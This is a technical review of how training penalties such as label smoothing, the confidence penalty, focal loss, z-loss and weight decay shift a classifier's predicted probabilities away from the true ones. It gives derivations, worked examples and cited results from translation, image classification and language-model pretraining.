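The claim therefore holds up well for the best attainable score. Meister and colleagues go further and propose that the model's entropy, however it is produced, explains most of the effect. On IWSLT'14, BLEU first rose and then fell as entropy increased, for every α. The normalised mutual information, a measure of dependence that ranges from 0 to 1, was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU but only 0.05 between α and BLEU. However, 0.25 is still modest, and the best IWSLT'14 models for different values of α had entropies of 0.40, 0.56 and 0.81.

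Meister and colleagues' own results also contradict the strong form of the claim, that only entropy matters. A permutation test rejected the hypothesis that α carries no further information about BLEU once the entropy is known (p < 0.05). With α close to 1, BLEU began to fall at lower entropies. The range of weights that came within 0.4 BLEU of the best model was also much narrower there than near α = 0, so they called label smoothing the hardest of these penalties to tune.

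In Pereyra and colleagues' experiments, however, the best ε for uniform smoothing was 0.1 on four tasks and 0.2 on a fifth. On the same five tasks, the best β for the confidence penalty ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in translation. The confidence penalty may tolerate more error in the weight on a given task, but a default weight works more reliably across tasks for smoothing.

### Why BLEU does not measure the probabilities

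BLEU measures only overlap with reference translations, so it depends on q only through the words the system chooses. Under greedy decoding, the system outputs the most probable word at each step, so halving all the logits would change the predicted probabilities and the log loss but leave every translation and its BLEU score unchanged.

The entropies in the table suggest how far the two can diverge. The confidence-penalty model with a BLEU of 37.5 had a normalised entropy of 0.81. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that corresponds to an even spread over about 1,700 words. A human translator's next word is very unlikely to be that uncertain on average.

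Meister and colleagues also sampled words from convolutional models in proportion to q. The scores below are for the IWSLT'14 validation set. Beam search here keeps five candidate translations and returns the most probable one.

| Normalised entropy | BLEU, beam search | BLEU, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 35.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 34.9 | 5.1 |
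| 0.75 to 1 | 34.6 | 1.5 |

Sampling from the true distribution would produce translations like those people write. When sampled, the high-entropy models produced almost nothing that matched the reference, even though their most probable translations were slightly better than those of the low-entropy models. Sampling exaggerates how far the models are from the true distribution, because one bad word can spoil the rest of a sentence.

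A more direct measure is the probability that a model gives to the reference translations in the test set. Meister and colleagues found that this probability often fell as entropy rose, so held-out log loss increased. Since log loss is H(p) + KL(p‖q) and H(p) is fixed, the model's distribution q had on average moved away from the true distribution p. This is evidence against their suggestion, based partly on higher BLEU scores, that entropy regularisation helps models match the true probabilities.

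The search more likely explains the better translations. Meister and colleagues cite a suggestion by Chorowski and Jaitly that an overconfident model cannot recover from a poor word choice because it gives the alternatives too little probability. Flatter distributions leave those alternatives probable enough for the search to consider. Consistent with this, the reference translation became less likely as entropy rose, but its likelihood increased relative to that of the model's top-ranked translation.

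### Later comparisons

These translation scores come from older models that Meister and colleagues trained separately for each language pair, so they do not show what either penalty would do in current language models. Newer studies of classifiers measure the predicted probabilities themselves and also find that neither penalty is better in general.

*PENEX* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) compared label smoothing with the confidence penalty on five image tasks and one news-classification task. The confidence penalty had the lower held-out log loss on four of the six tasks, and label smoothing on the other two. Label smoothing had the higher accuracy on five, but most of the differences were within sampling error. On ImageNet, where Kladny and colleagues used default settings instead of tuning them, label smoothing barely changed the log loss (2.180, against 2.175 without it), while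 the confidence penalty lowered it to 1.972.

More recently, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) combined label smoothing with the confidence penalty in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained classifiers on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as scans from a different machine. Among networks trained from scratch, those with both penalties had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. Neither penalty alone did as well consistently. They used ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1 both separately and together, so the combined networks had more regularisation in total, and a stronger setting of one penalty might have done as well. The advantage over plain cross-entropy was no longer consistent once they recalibrated the outputs after training, for example by dividing all logits by a constant fitted on validation data.

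### Label correction reverses the sign

A method for noisy labels uses the same entropy term with the opposite sign. Yi and colleagues set the losses side by side. In the present notation, for one example, they are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log q(y) |
| Label smoothing | (1 − ε) · [−log q(y)] + ε · H(u, q) |
| Confidence penalty | (1 − ε) · [−log q(y)] − ε · H(q) |
| Label correction | (1 − ε) · [−log q(y)] + ε · H(q) |

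Label correction mixes the one-hot label with the network's own prediction q, giving the target (1 − ε) times the label plus ε times q. The cross-entropy between this target and q contains ε · H(q, q), which is ε times the entropy of q. The loss therefore penalises entropy, and this term falls as the prediction becomes sharper. In terms of divergence, label correction subtracts ε · KL(q‖u) from the loss, which pushes the output away from the uniform distribution u.

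An early version is "soft bootstrapping", from *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014). They point out that it is equivalent to minimum-entropy regularisation. This holds only if the gradient passes through the target as well as the prediction. If the software treats the target as a constant, the gradient is q minus the target, which equals (1 − ε) times the ordinary gradient. This reduces the effect of each label but does not by itself sharpen the predictions.

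In *ProSelfLC*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) make ε grow with training time and with the confidence of the prediction, so that the network can overrule labels that are probably wrong. Suppose an image is annotated with the third of three labels, but late in training the network predicts (0.95, 0.01, 0.04). With ε = 0.8 the target becomes (0.76, 0.008, 0.232), which favours the first label. Neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty can do this, because, as Wang and colleagues prove, both keep the annotated label most probable in the target and give all the others equal probability.

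They use their accuracy results on noisy data to defend rewarding low entropy rather than penalising it. They also report that the confidence of networks trained on very noisy labels stays well below their accuracy until the networks begin to memorise the errors. Cross-entropy should have this effect. If 40% of the labels are random errors, a clear image of a 4 is labelled 4 only about 60% of the time, so 0.6 is the correct probability for the training labels. Sharpening makes sense if the goal is to predict the probabilities of the clean labels instead. But the amount of sharpening in label correction depends on ε and the network's own confidence, and nothing in the loss ties it to the actual error rate.

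## The probabilities that minimise each penalised loss

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and label correction each add a term to cross-entropy. This term depends on the output q but not on the observed label. Unless it is constant, it moves the population minimiser away from p for at least some p. The direction and size of the shift depend on the term.

### Why a penalty on q moves the minimum

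Let R(q) be the penalty, including its weight. At a given input the expected loss is

−Σₖ p(k) log q(k) + R(q)

Suppose that R is differentiable and that every entry of p is positive. At a minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one label to another leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The derivative with respect to q(k) must therefore have the same value, μ, for every label:

−p(k)/q(k) + ∂R/∂q(k) = μ

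If the minimum lies at q = p, the first term is −1 for every label, so ∂R/∂q(k) must equal μ + 1 for every label. Moving probability between labels at that point therefore doesn't change R to first order. For the minimum to lie at p for every p with positive entries, this must hold at every such distribution. A straight line of such distributions joins any two of them, and R cannot change along it, so R is constant.

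The proof works for any differentiable, strictly proper loss, not only cross-entropy. The expected loss is flat at q = p, so if p is still the minimiser after a penalty is added, the penalty must be flat there too. For cross-entropy, R need not even be differentiable. If p minimises the penalised loss for every p, then R(p) − R(q) ≤ KL(p‖q) for every pair of distributions. KL divergence shrinks with the square of the distance, so over n equal steps from one distribution to another, R can change by at most about c/n² per step and c/n in total, for some constant c. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the total change must be zero.

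The qualifier "whatever p is" is needed because a penalty can leave the minimum at a particular p if the penalty is flat there. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are both flat at the uniform distribution, and a confidence penalty with an entropy threshold Γ is flat wherever the entropy exceeds Γ. The result also applies only to penalties that are functions of q. A term that also depends on the label, or on a property of the logits that softmax discards, can leave the minimum at p.

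For a weak penalty, the same condition gives the approximate shift. Let g(k) be the derivative of R with respect to q(k), evaluated at q = p, and let ḡ be its average over labels drawn from p. Then

q(k) − p(k) ≈ −p(k) · [g(k) − ḡ]

The penalty lowers the probability of labels where its slope is above average and raises the probability of the others. The shift grows in proportion to the penalty's weight, but the excess log loss, KL(p‖q), grows with the square of the weight, so a light penalty adds very little log loss even with unlimited data.

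### The minimiser under label smoothing

Smoothing replaces each one-hot label with the target s. Averaged over labels drawn from p, these targets equal (1 − ε)p + εu, and the expected loss is the cross-entropy between that mixture and q. By Gibbs' inequality its only minimum is

q(k) = (1 − ε) · p(k) + ε/K

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) derives the same mixture and describes it as a softened version of the true conditional distribution. For the smudged digit, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the mixture is (0.663, 0.213, 0.123). The excess log loss is 0.004. Doubling ε to 0.2 raises it to 0.014, nearly four times as much.

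Label smoothing changes each label's probability by ε · (1/K − p(k)), so labels above 1/K lose probability and labels below it gain. The most probable label therefore loses probability unless p is uniform. The difference between any two labels' probabilities is multiplied by 1 − ε, which keeps the labels in the same order. The minimising probabilities all lie between ε/K and 1 − ε + ε/K, even when p(k) is 0 or 1.

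Smoothing also preserves the ranking of inputs by their top probability, because it applies the same increasing function to all of them. Xia and colleagues point out that this holds for a trained model only where the model fits the data well.

### The minimiser under the confidence penalty

Here R(q) = β Σₖ q(k) log q(k), whose derivative is β(log q(k) + 1). Substituting this in the first-order condition and multiplying by q(k) gives

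p(k) = q(k) · [β log q(k) + β − μ]

Summing over the labels removes the unknown μ. The left side sums to 1 and the right side to −βH(q) + β − μ, so β − μ = 1 + βH(q), and

p(k) = q(k) · [1 + β(log q(k) + H(q))]

This equation gives p directly from q, but defines q only implicitly, because H(q) depends on the probability of every label. A computer can solve it for q by iteration. The solution is unique because the expected log loss is convex in q and the penalty is strictly convex.

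The equation also shows that q ranks the classes in the same order as p. Dividing both sides by q(k) leaves the ratio p(k)/q(k) on the left and the bracket on the right, which grows with q(k). A label with a higher q therefore has a higher ratio, and hence a higher p, while labels with equal q have equal p. For the most probable label, −log q(k) is at most the average H(q), with equality only when q is uniform. The bracket for that label is therefore at least 1, so the top probability under q never exceeds the one under p, and equals it only when p is uniform.

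With β = 0.1, the probabilities that minimise the loss for the smudged digit are about (0.670, 0.215, 0.115), with an excess log loss of 0.002. This is close to the result for smoothing, but the threshold is now exp(−H(q)), which is 0.43 for this digit, instead of 1/K. Labels whose predicted probability q is above the threshold have lost probability, and those below it have gained.

With two classes the equation simplifies. If p and q stand for the probability of the first class,

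p = q + β · q(1 − q) · log [q/(1 − q)]

The following table gives the minimisers for several true probabilities.

| True probability | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.550 |
| 0.8 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.655 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.934 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.99995 | 0.782 |

When the true probability is 0.6, light label smoothing and the confidence penalty with β = 0.1 have nearly the same effect. When the label is certain, smoothing gives the impossible class a probability of 0.05, about a thousand times the 0.00005 it gets under the confidence penalty. Smoothing shifts predictions most when the label is certain, while this confidence penalty has its greatest effect, a reduction of 0.022, when the true probability is about 0.85. A large β removes the confidence penalty's advantage for certain labels, and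 with β = 1 no prediction can exceed 0.782.

The effect of the confidence penalty also depends heavily on the number of labels. It gives each label that cannot occur the probability exp(−1/β − H(q)), which is tiny, but these probabilities add up when there are many labels. With β = 0.1, the probability of a label that is certain to occur falls to 0.968 with 1,000 labels and to 0.81 with 50,000, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives that label 0.90 in both cases, so it lowers the probability more than the confidence penalty does with 1,000 labels and less with 50,000.

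These formulas help to explain why the translation models of Meister and colleagues predicted such flat distributions. If the next word is certain and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the loss for label smoothing with β = 0.50 has its minimum at a normalised entropy of 0.40, the same as that of the IWSLT'14 model trained with that weight. With the confidence penalty at β = 0.76, the minimum is at 0.88, where the certain word has a probability of just 0.17, and the trained model had an entropy of 0.81. The agreement is looser on WMT'14, where the confidence-penalty model had an entropy of 0.55 and the same calculation gives 0.67. The high entropies therefore come largely from the loss itself, not from uncertainty the models found in the text.

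Unlike smoothing, the confidence penalty can change how inputs rank by top probability, even at the exact minimum. Suppose that β = 0.1, one input has p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another has p = (0.51, 0.245, 0.245). The top probability of the first stays at about 0.500, because its entropy is almost exactly −log 0.5, which makes the bracket in the equation almost exactly 1. The second has a higher entropy, about 1.03 against 0.69, and its top probability falls to 0.493, so a system that sorts inputs by confidence would put them in the wrong order.

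### A biased loss that can raise confidence

A loss can keep the order of the classes without always lowering the top probability. The focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the observed label's probability grows:

−(1 − q(y))^γ · log q(y)

When γ = 0, this loss is cross-entropy. The argument about penalties on q does not apply here because the extra factor depends on the label, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly proper only at γ = 0. For the smudged digit with γ = 1, the minimiser is about (0.60, 0.26, 0.14), a much larger shift than either light penalty causes.

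They also prove that the minimiser understates the top probability when its top output is between 0.5 and 1, but can overstate it when that output is low. For γ = 1, their conditions imply that the minimiser is overconfident when its top output is at most e⁻² (0.135) and underconfident when it is at least e⁻¹ (0.368), unless p is spread evenly over some of the labels and zero on the rest. Between these values, the direction depends on the probabilities of the other labels. A top output as low as 0.135 requires at least eight classes, so the first condition cannot be met with fewer.

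### Other proper losses and f-divergence objectives

One can also change the loss and leave the minimum where it was. The simplest way is to add another proper loss. The Brier score of a prediction, written out, is

Σₖ q(k)² − 2q(y) + 1

The Brier score's first term, Σₖ q(k)², penalises concentrated predictions regardless of the label, much as the confidence penalty does, and on its own would pull q towards the uniform distribution. Its second term, −2q(y), rewards the probability given to the observed label y and on its own would make predictions overconfident. The two biases cancel exactly, because the expected score is Σₖ (q(k) − p(k))² plus a constant, which is smallest when q = p. Adding any positive multiple of the score to cross-entropy therefore leaves the minimiser at p.

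A less familiar family starts from f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function f of their ratio. KL divergence is one member. Novello and Tonello (2024), in *f-Divergence Based Classification*, train a network to maximise an objective built from such a divergence. At one input, with one output T(k) per class, the expected objective is

Σₖ [p(k) · T(k) − f\*(T(k))]

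where f\* is another convex function, the conjugate of f. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(k) = f\*′(T(k)). The raw outputs need not be probabilities, but the derivative of f\* converts the optimal outputs into the true ones.

Their own proposal, the "shifted log" divergence, shows the conversion at work. After a change of variable from T to D, each class contributes log D(k) − (1 + p(k)) · D(k) to the expected objective. This is greatest at

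D(k) = 1/(1 + p(k)), and so p(k) = (1 − D(k))/D(k)

For the smudged digit, the optimal outputs are (0.588, 0.833, 0.909). The most probable class has the lowest output, so reading these numbers as probabilities would be badly misleading. The conversion turns them back into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The KL member of the family needs no conversion, and Novello and Tonello show that it is exactly cross-entropy when the output is a softmax.

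Whether a loss is biased thus depends partly on how one interprets its output. The minimiser q under label smoothing or the confidence penalty is also a known, invertible function of p when the weight is known. Engineers who use f-divergence objectives routinely convert the output back to p, whereas most users of label smoothing treat q itself as the estimate of p.

An optimum at p does not guarantee high test accuracy. The objective that Novello and Tonello derive from the Pearson χ² divergence also has its optimum at p, and it is the Brier score apart from sign and a constant. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, however, it gave far lower test accuracy than cross-entropy.

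| Network on CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | Shifted log | Pearson χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 72.7% | 73.6% | 37.2% |
| DLA | 76.3% | 78.7% | 58.0% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.6% | 74.8% | 46.0% |

All three objectives identify p given unlimited data and a flexible model. The gaps in accuracy must therefore come from finite data and the training process, including a starting learning rate of 0.1 that may suit some objectives better than others. Accuracy doesn't show which objective gives the best probabilities. Novello and Tonello compared estimates with known distributions in two small problems with continuous variables. There, too, objectives with the same optimum gave visibly different estimates, and the KL objective was among the better ones in only one problem.

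### The z-loss in language models

Large language models often add a penalty that acts on the logits but can leave q untouched. A language model is a classifier whose labels are the words, or pieces of words, in its vocabulary. The z-loss penalises the squared logarithm of softmax's normaliser, Z = Σⱼ exp z(j):

−log q(y) + λ · (log Z)²

Adding a constant a to every logit leaves q as it was but changes log Z by a. For any distribution with positive entries, one can therefore set z(k) = log q(k), which makes Z equal to 1 and the penalty zero. The gradient confirms that the minimum stays at p. The expected derivative with respect to z(k) is

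q(k) − p(k) + 2λ · log Z · q(k)

The first two terms cancel when summed over the labels, leaving 2λ log Z. This sum must be zero at a minimum, so log Z = 0 and the condition reduces to q = p. The smudged digit's logits (4, 1, 0) give log Z = 4.066. Subtracting 4.066 from each logit removes the whole penalty without changing any probability.

The same reasoning applies to other penalties on logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves q unchanged but can change the penalty. If the smallest penalty that can be reached this way is the same for every q, the minimiser stays at p. This is true of the variant in the Baichuan 2 models, which penalises the square of the largest logit, but not of an ℓ2 penalty on the logits.

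Engineers use the z-loss to keep training numerically stable. Computers store large numbers with coarser spacing, and softmax amplifies the rounding error. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first label should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 to 128 reduces it to 0.091. When logits grow without limit, the loss can spike and then recover, or diverge slowly, as *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes.

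Google's PaLM language model made the technique well known in 2022, and the usual weight is still λ = 10⁻⁴. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports this value for the open OLMo 2 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports largely identical hyperparameters for their successors. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) reports the same weight for a Spanish cybersecurity model with only 42 million parameters.

Training runs sometimes use a different z-loss weight from the one configured or planned. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a published OLMo 2 configuration sets the weight to 10⁻⁵, but the training program applies its default of 10⁻⁴ instead. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose developers planned to use 10⁻⁴, but a bug set the weight to zero. When they saw the largest logit still growing, they introduced the penalty partway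 through training and had to lower the weight to 10⁻⁶, because larger values destabilised the network. The logits then levelled off. Such errors don't change the population minimiser of the z-loss, which is the same at every λ, whereas errors of this size in a label-smoothing rate would change the predicted probabilities noticeably.

Real networks compute their logits from shared parameters, so they cannot shift them freely at every input, and a heavily weighted z-loss can still affect the predictions. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, found that versions of the penalty gave comparable validation perplexity at low penalty weights, but involved trade-offs between prediction quality and numerical behaviour at high penalty weights.

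One of Kim's variants changes the probabilities that minimise the loss. It subtracts the mean logit, so that the logits average zero, and then penalises (log Z − log K)². Centring by itself does not change the probabilities, but it means that shifting all the logits equally can no longer reduce the penalty. Since z(k) = log q(k) + log Z, an average of zero means that log Z equals the average of −log q(k), which is log K + KL(u‖q). The penalty is therefore λ · KL(u‖q)², the square of the label-smoothing penalty. Its effect is small at the usual weights. For example, if KL(u‖q) is 10 and λ is 10⁻⁴, the slope of the penalty matches label smoothing with ε of about 0.002.

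The argument also does not apply to every penalty called a z-loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a Yandex language model, reports applying a z-loss to activations inside the network after a trial run became unstable. Adding a constant to those activations changes what the later layers compute, so this penalty cannot be reduced by a constant shift that is certain to leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. The paper reports no loss of benchmark performance, but benchmark scores are a poor measure of small shifts in probabilities.

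Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of up to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, and some runs with the standard z-loss still diverged at the highest rates. They point out that the z-loss restrains large positive logits but does not stop a single logit from becoming very negative. It also puts no limit on how confident predictions can become. If an input occurs once, with the label 4, logits of 0 for that label and −a for the other two bring both the log loss and the z-loss towards zero as a grows.

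Label smoothing and the confidence penalty limit confidence through the same shift that biases the minimum when data are unlimited. Losses with an unbiased minimum, including cross-entropy with an added Brier score and the shifted log objective, do not limit confidence in this way.

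## ℓ2 penalties on weights and on logits

The penalties covered so far act on the output q at each input separately, so the minimising probabilities at an input depend only on p at that input. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², acts on weights that all inputs share, so its effect on one prediction also depends on the other inputs and on the features, including their units.

### Shrinkage in logistic regression

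Logistic regression shows the effect most simply. Let the label y be 1 or 0, let q be the predicted probability of a 1, and let the logit be w·x + b, where the intercept b is a constant. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the logit is q − y, and the derivative of the logit with respect to w is x. At the minimum of the average loss plus the penalty, therefore,

average of (q − y)x = −λw

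Without the penalty, the right side is zero, so the average of qx equals the average of yx for every feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for digits with a closed loop and 0 for the rest. The predicted probabilities for the looped digits then add up to the number of looped digits with y = 1. With the penalty, the total is below that number if the feature's weight is positive and above it if the weight is negative.

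Engineers usually leave the intercept out of the penalty. Its own condition is then that the average of q − y is zero, so the average prediction still equals the base rate in the training data. Taking the dot product of the first condition with w gives

average of (q − y)(w·x) = −λ‖w‖²

Predictions therefore shrink towards the base rate, so on average they are too low where the logit is high and too high where it is low. With several correlated features, a few individual predictions can move away from the base rate.

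For example, suppose two equally common groups have true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a single feature is +1 in the first group and −1 in the second. With unlimited data, the fits are as follows.

| λ | Weight w | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.490 | 0.110 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.433 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.300 |

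Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 pulls every prediction towards 1/K, so it would leave the first group at 0.5, raise the second to 0.14 and raise the average prediction to 0.32. This penalty pulls predictions towards the base rate instead.

The effect of the weight penalty also depends on the feature's units. If the feature is +2 and −2 instead, half the weight produces the same logits with a quarter of the penalty. At λ = 0.1 the predictions become 0.477 and 0.123, although the groups are the same.

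### A fixed prior and a fixed penalty

Statisticians often interpret the penalty as a prior belief about the weights. Suppose that, before seeing any data, one expects each weight to follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The negative logarithm of this prior is ‖w‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant. The most probable weights given N examples therefore minimise the sum of the N log losses plus ‖w‖²/(2τ²). Dividing by N turns the sum into an average and gives

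λ = 1/(Nτ²)

With τ = 1, λ is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000. The prior's share of the average loss falls as 1/N, and its effect on the predictions vanishes as N grows.

A fixed λ, by contrast, has the same effect however much data there is. In the example above, λ = 0.1 always gives the first group a probability of 0.433. With a million examples, this λ corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is hard to defend as a belief when the unpenalised weight is 1.10. It therefore matters whether a program adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the sum of the losses, which makes the penalty a fixed prior, or to their average, which shifts the predictions by an amount that does not shrink with more data.

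### Why weights diverge without a penalty

A training set is linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression then grow without bound, as in Wu and colleagues' analysis, because scaling up the separating weights always raises the probability of every observed label.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how the weights diverge. After t steps of gradient descent, their length is roughly proportional to log t, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the direction converges only about as fast as 1/log t, so the classifier can keep improving long after the training loss is close to zero.

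The probabilities can get worse at the same time. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation log loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation log loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise deciding when to stop based on validation error, since the rising loss reflects a larger weight norm rather than a worse classifier. That is sensible if only the chosen label matters, but for anyone who uses the probabilities, the rise means that q has moved further from p on average.

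Any positive λ stops the divergence. With w = 0 and the best intercept, the average loss is at most log 2, so the penalty at the minimum cannot exceed log 2. The length of the weight vector is therefore at most √(2 log 2/λ), or 11.8 for λ = 0.01. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the direction of the penalised solution approaches the same maximum-margin separator as λ goes to zero, so a very weak penalty limits confidence while keeping almost the same decision boundary. Unpenalised logistic regression can also be overconfident on data it cannot separate, if there are many features relative to examples.

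### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

Deep networks usually contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before such a layer quadruples the ℓ2 penalty on those weights but leaves the output unchanged, because the layer cancels the doubling of its inputs.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence. Shrinking these weights towards zero removes their penalty without changing any prediction, so the penalty does not favour one function over another. The z-loss leaves the minimum at p for a similar reason, since a shift of all the logits removes it.

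The penalty still affects training. If the output does not depend on the length of the weights, multiplying them by α divides the gradient by α. Each step is then smaller and acts on longer weights, so the change in their direction is divided by α². For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². For Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient to a standard size, it is η/‖w‖. Weight decay keeps the weights short, which keeps the effective learning rate high and training fast.

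In van Laarhoven's model of late training, gradient noise lengthens the weights and decay shortens them, until their length is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. Substituting this length into η/‖w‖² gives an effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ). Van Laarhoven prints √(η/λ), which must be a slip, because van Laarhoven also found that the best η is inversely proportional to λ. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, resetting the weights to length 1 after every step nearly eliminated the influence of λ on test error.

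*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that, without weight decay, the effective learning rate of a network with batch normalisation fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs. Training without weight decay, but with the effective learning rates it would have produced, gave nearly all of its benefit to generalisation.

The last layer is an exception, because its outputs are the logits and normally no normalisation follows it. Shrinking its weights shrinks the logits and lowers the confidence, as in logistic regression. This exception matters a great deal for predicted probabilities, because the last layer alone can set the scale of the logits. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) discusses AdamC, a training method with corrected weight decay that treats every linear layer except the last as normalised.

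In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that weight decay "is never useful as an explicit regularizer". They trained image networks that ended with the same training loss and the same ℓ2 norm of the weights, and hence the same penalised loss, but the networks that started with a large learning rate had a lower test error. The penalised loss therefore does not determine which network results from training. Test error does not depend on the scale of the logits, however, so the experiment does not show how weight decay affects the predicted probabilities.

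### Weight decay in large language models

For plain gradient descent, an ℓ2 penalty and weight decay are the same thing. The penalty adds λw to the gradient g, and the step becomes

w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

which shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion and then takes the ordinary step. Under Adam the two differ. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, and if the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides λw as well. Weights with large gradients then shrink less than the others.

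AdamW, from *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient step, so all weights shrink at the same rate. The paper proves that no ℓ2 coefficient produces the same updates under an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Developers of language models generally use AdamW or similar methods. Their weight decay is therefore not an ℓ2 term added to cross-entropy, and the formula for logistic regression does not describe where training ends.

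Decoupled decay can still move that end point. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) considers a single weight with loss (a/2)(w − c)². Gradient descent with constant decay settles at ac/(a + λ) instead of c, which is 9% too low for a = 1 and λ = 0.1. Apte multiplies the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so that the decay fades faster than the gradient steps and training can reach the original minimum. In a language model with about 930 million parameters, this change cut the steps needed to reach a given validation loss from 374,000 to 264,000. The proof assumes that the learning rate goes to zero, but in this run it fell only to a tenth of its peak, so the decay never faded completely.

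Most of the evidence on how much constant decay distorts a language model's probabilities in practice comes from models that see each passage of text only once. Their training loss estimates H(p) + KL(p‖q) on new text, so a substantial bias should raise this loss. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) gives validation losses for a model with 130 million parameters: 3.112 without decay, 3.096 at λ = 0.2 and 3.106 at λ = 0.5. Even at λ = 0.5 the loss was slightly lower than without decay, so any bias raised the loss by less than better training lowered it.

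The gain comes mainly from the effective learning rate. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that, for one step with update U, the vector (1 − ηλ)w − ηU has the same direction as w − [η/(1 − ηλ)]U. Decay therefore rescales the step but adds no new direction. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) concludes that, in layers whose output does not depend on the length of the weights, decay does not directly favour simpler functions.

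A language model's output depends partly on the length of its weights, so the explanation needs to be tested by experiment. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained one model with λ = 0.1 and another with no decay, adjusting the second model's learning rate at each step to match the first one's effective rate. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 that resulted from changing only the random seed. Because their losses were nearly equal, the two models were about equally far from p on average, though their individual predictions could still differ. D'Angelo and colleagues had earlier matched loss curves in the same way for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They also found that weight decay prevented training from diverging at low numerical precision.

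When training data are repeated, weight decay returns to its older role of protecting against overfitting. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), removing weight decay did not harm ordinary next-word models with a billion parameters when they were trained once on 96 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it severely worsened the validation loss when they were trained on one billion tokens 96 times.

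The best penalty strength also depends on how long training lasts. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss with 20 training tokens per parameter. With 140 tokens per parameter, the usual default of 0.1 was the best of the three values they tried. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that λ = 0.5 beat 0.1 for most optimisers, except in the longest runs. Treating the penalty as a fixed prior would also imply a smaller λ with more data, but models that rarely see the same text twice have little overfitting for a prior to prevent.

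Developers may have a reason to accept worse probabilities. In Han and colleagues' 140-token setting, the model with λ = 0.3 had a higher validation loss than the one with λ = 0.1 but did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

### An ℓ2 penalty on the logits

Penalising the logits instead of the weights brings back a separate minimiser for each input. The expected loss is H(p, q) + (λ/2)‖z‖², and its gradient with respect to the logits is q − p + λz. At the minimum,

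p = q + λz

Both p and q sum to 1, so the logits sum to zero. Labels with positive logits lose probability and labels with negative logits gain it. Both q(k) and λz(k) increase with the logit, so q ranks the labels in the same order as p. The most probable label loses probability unless p is uniform.

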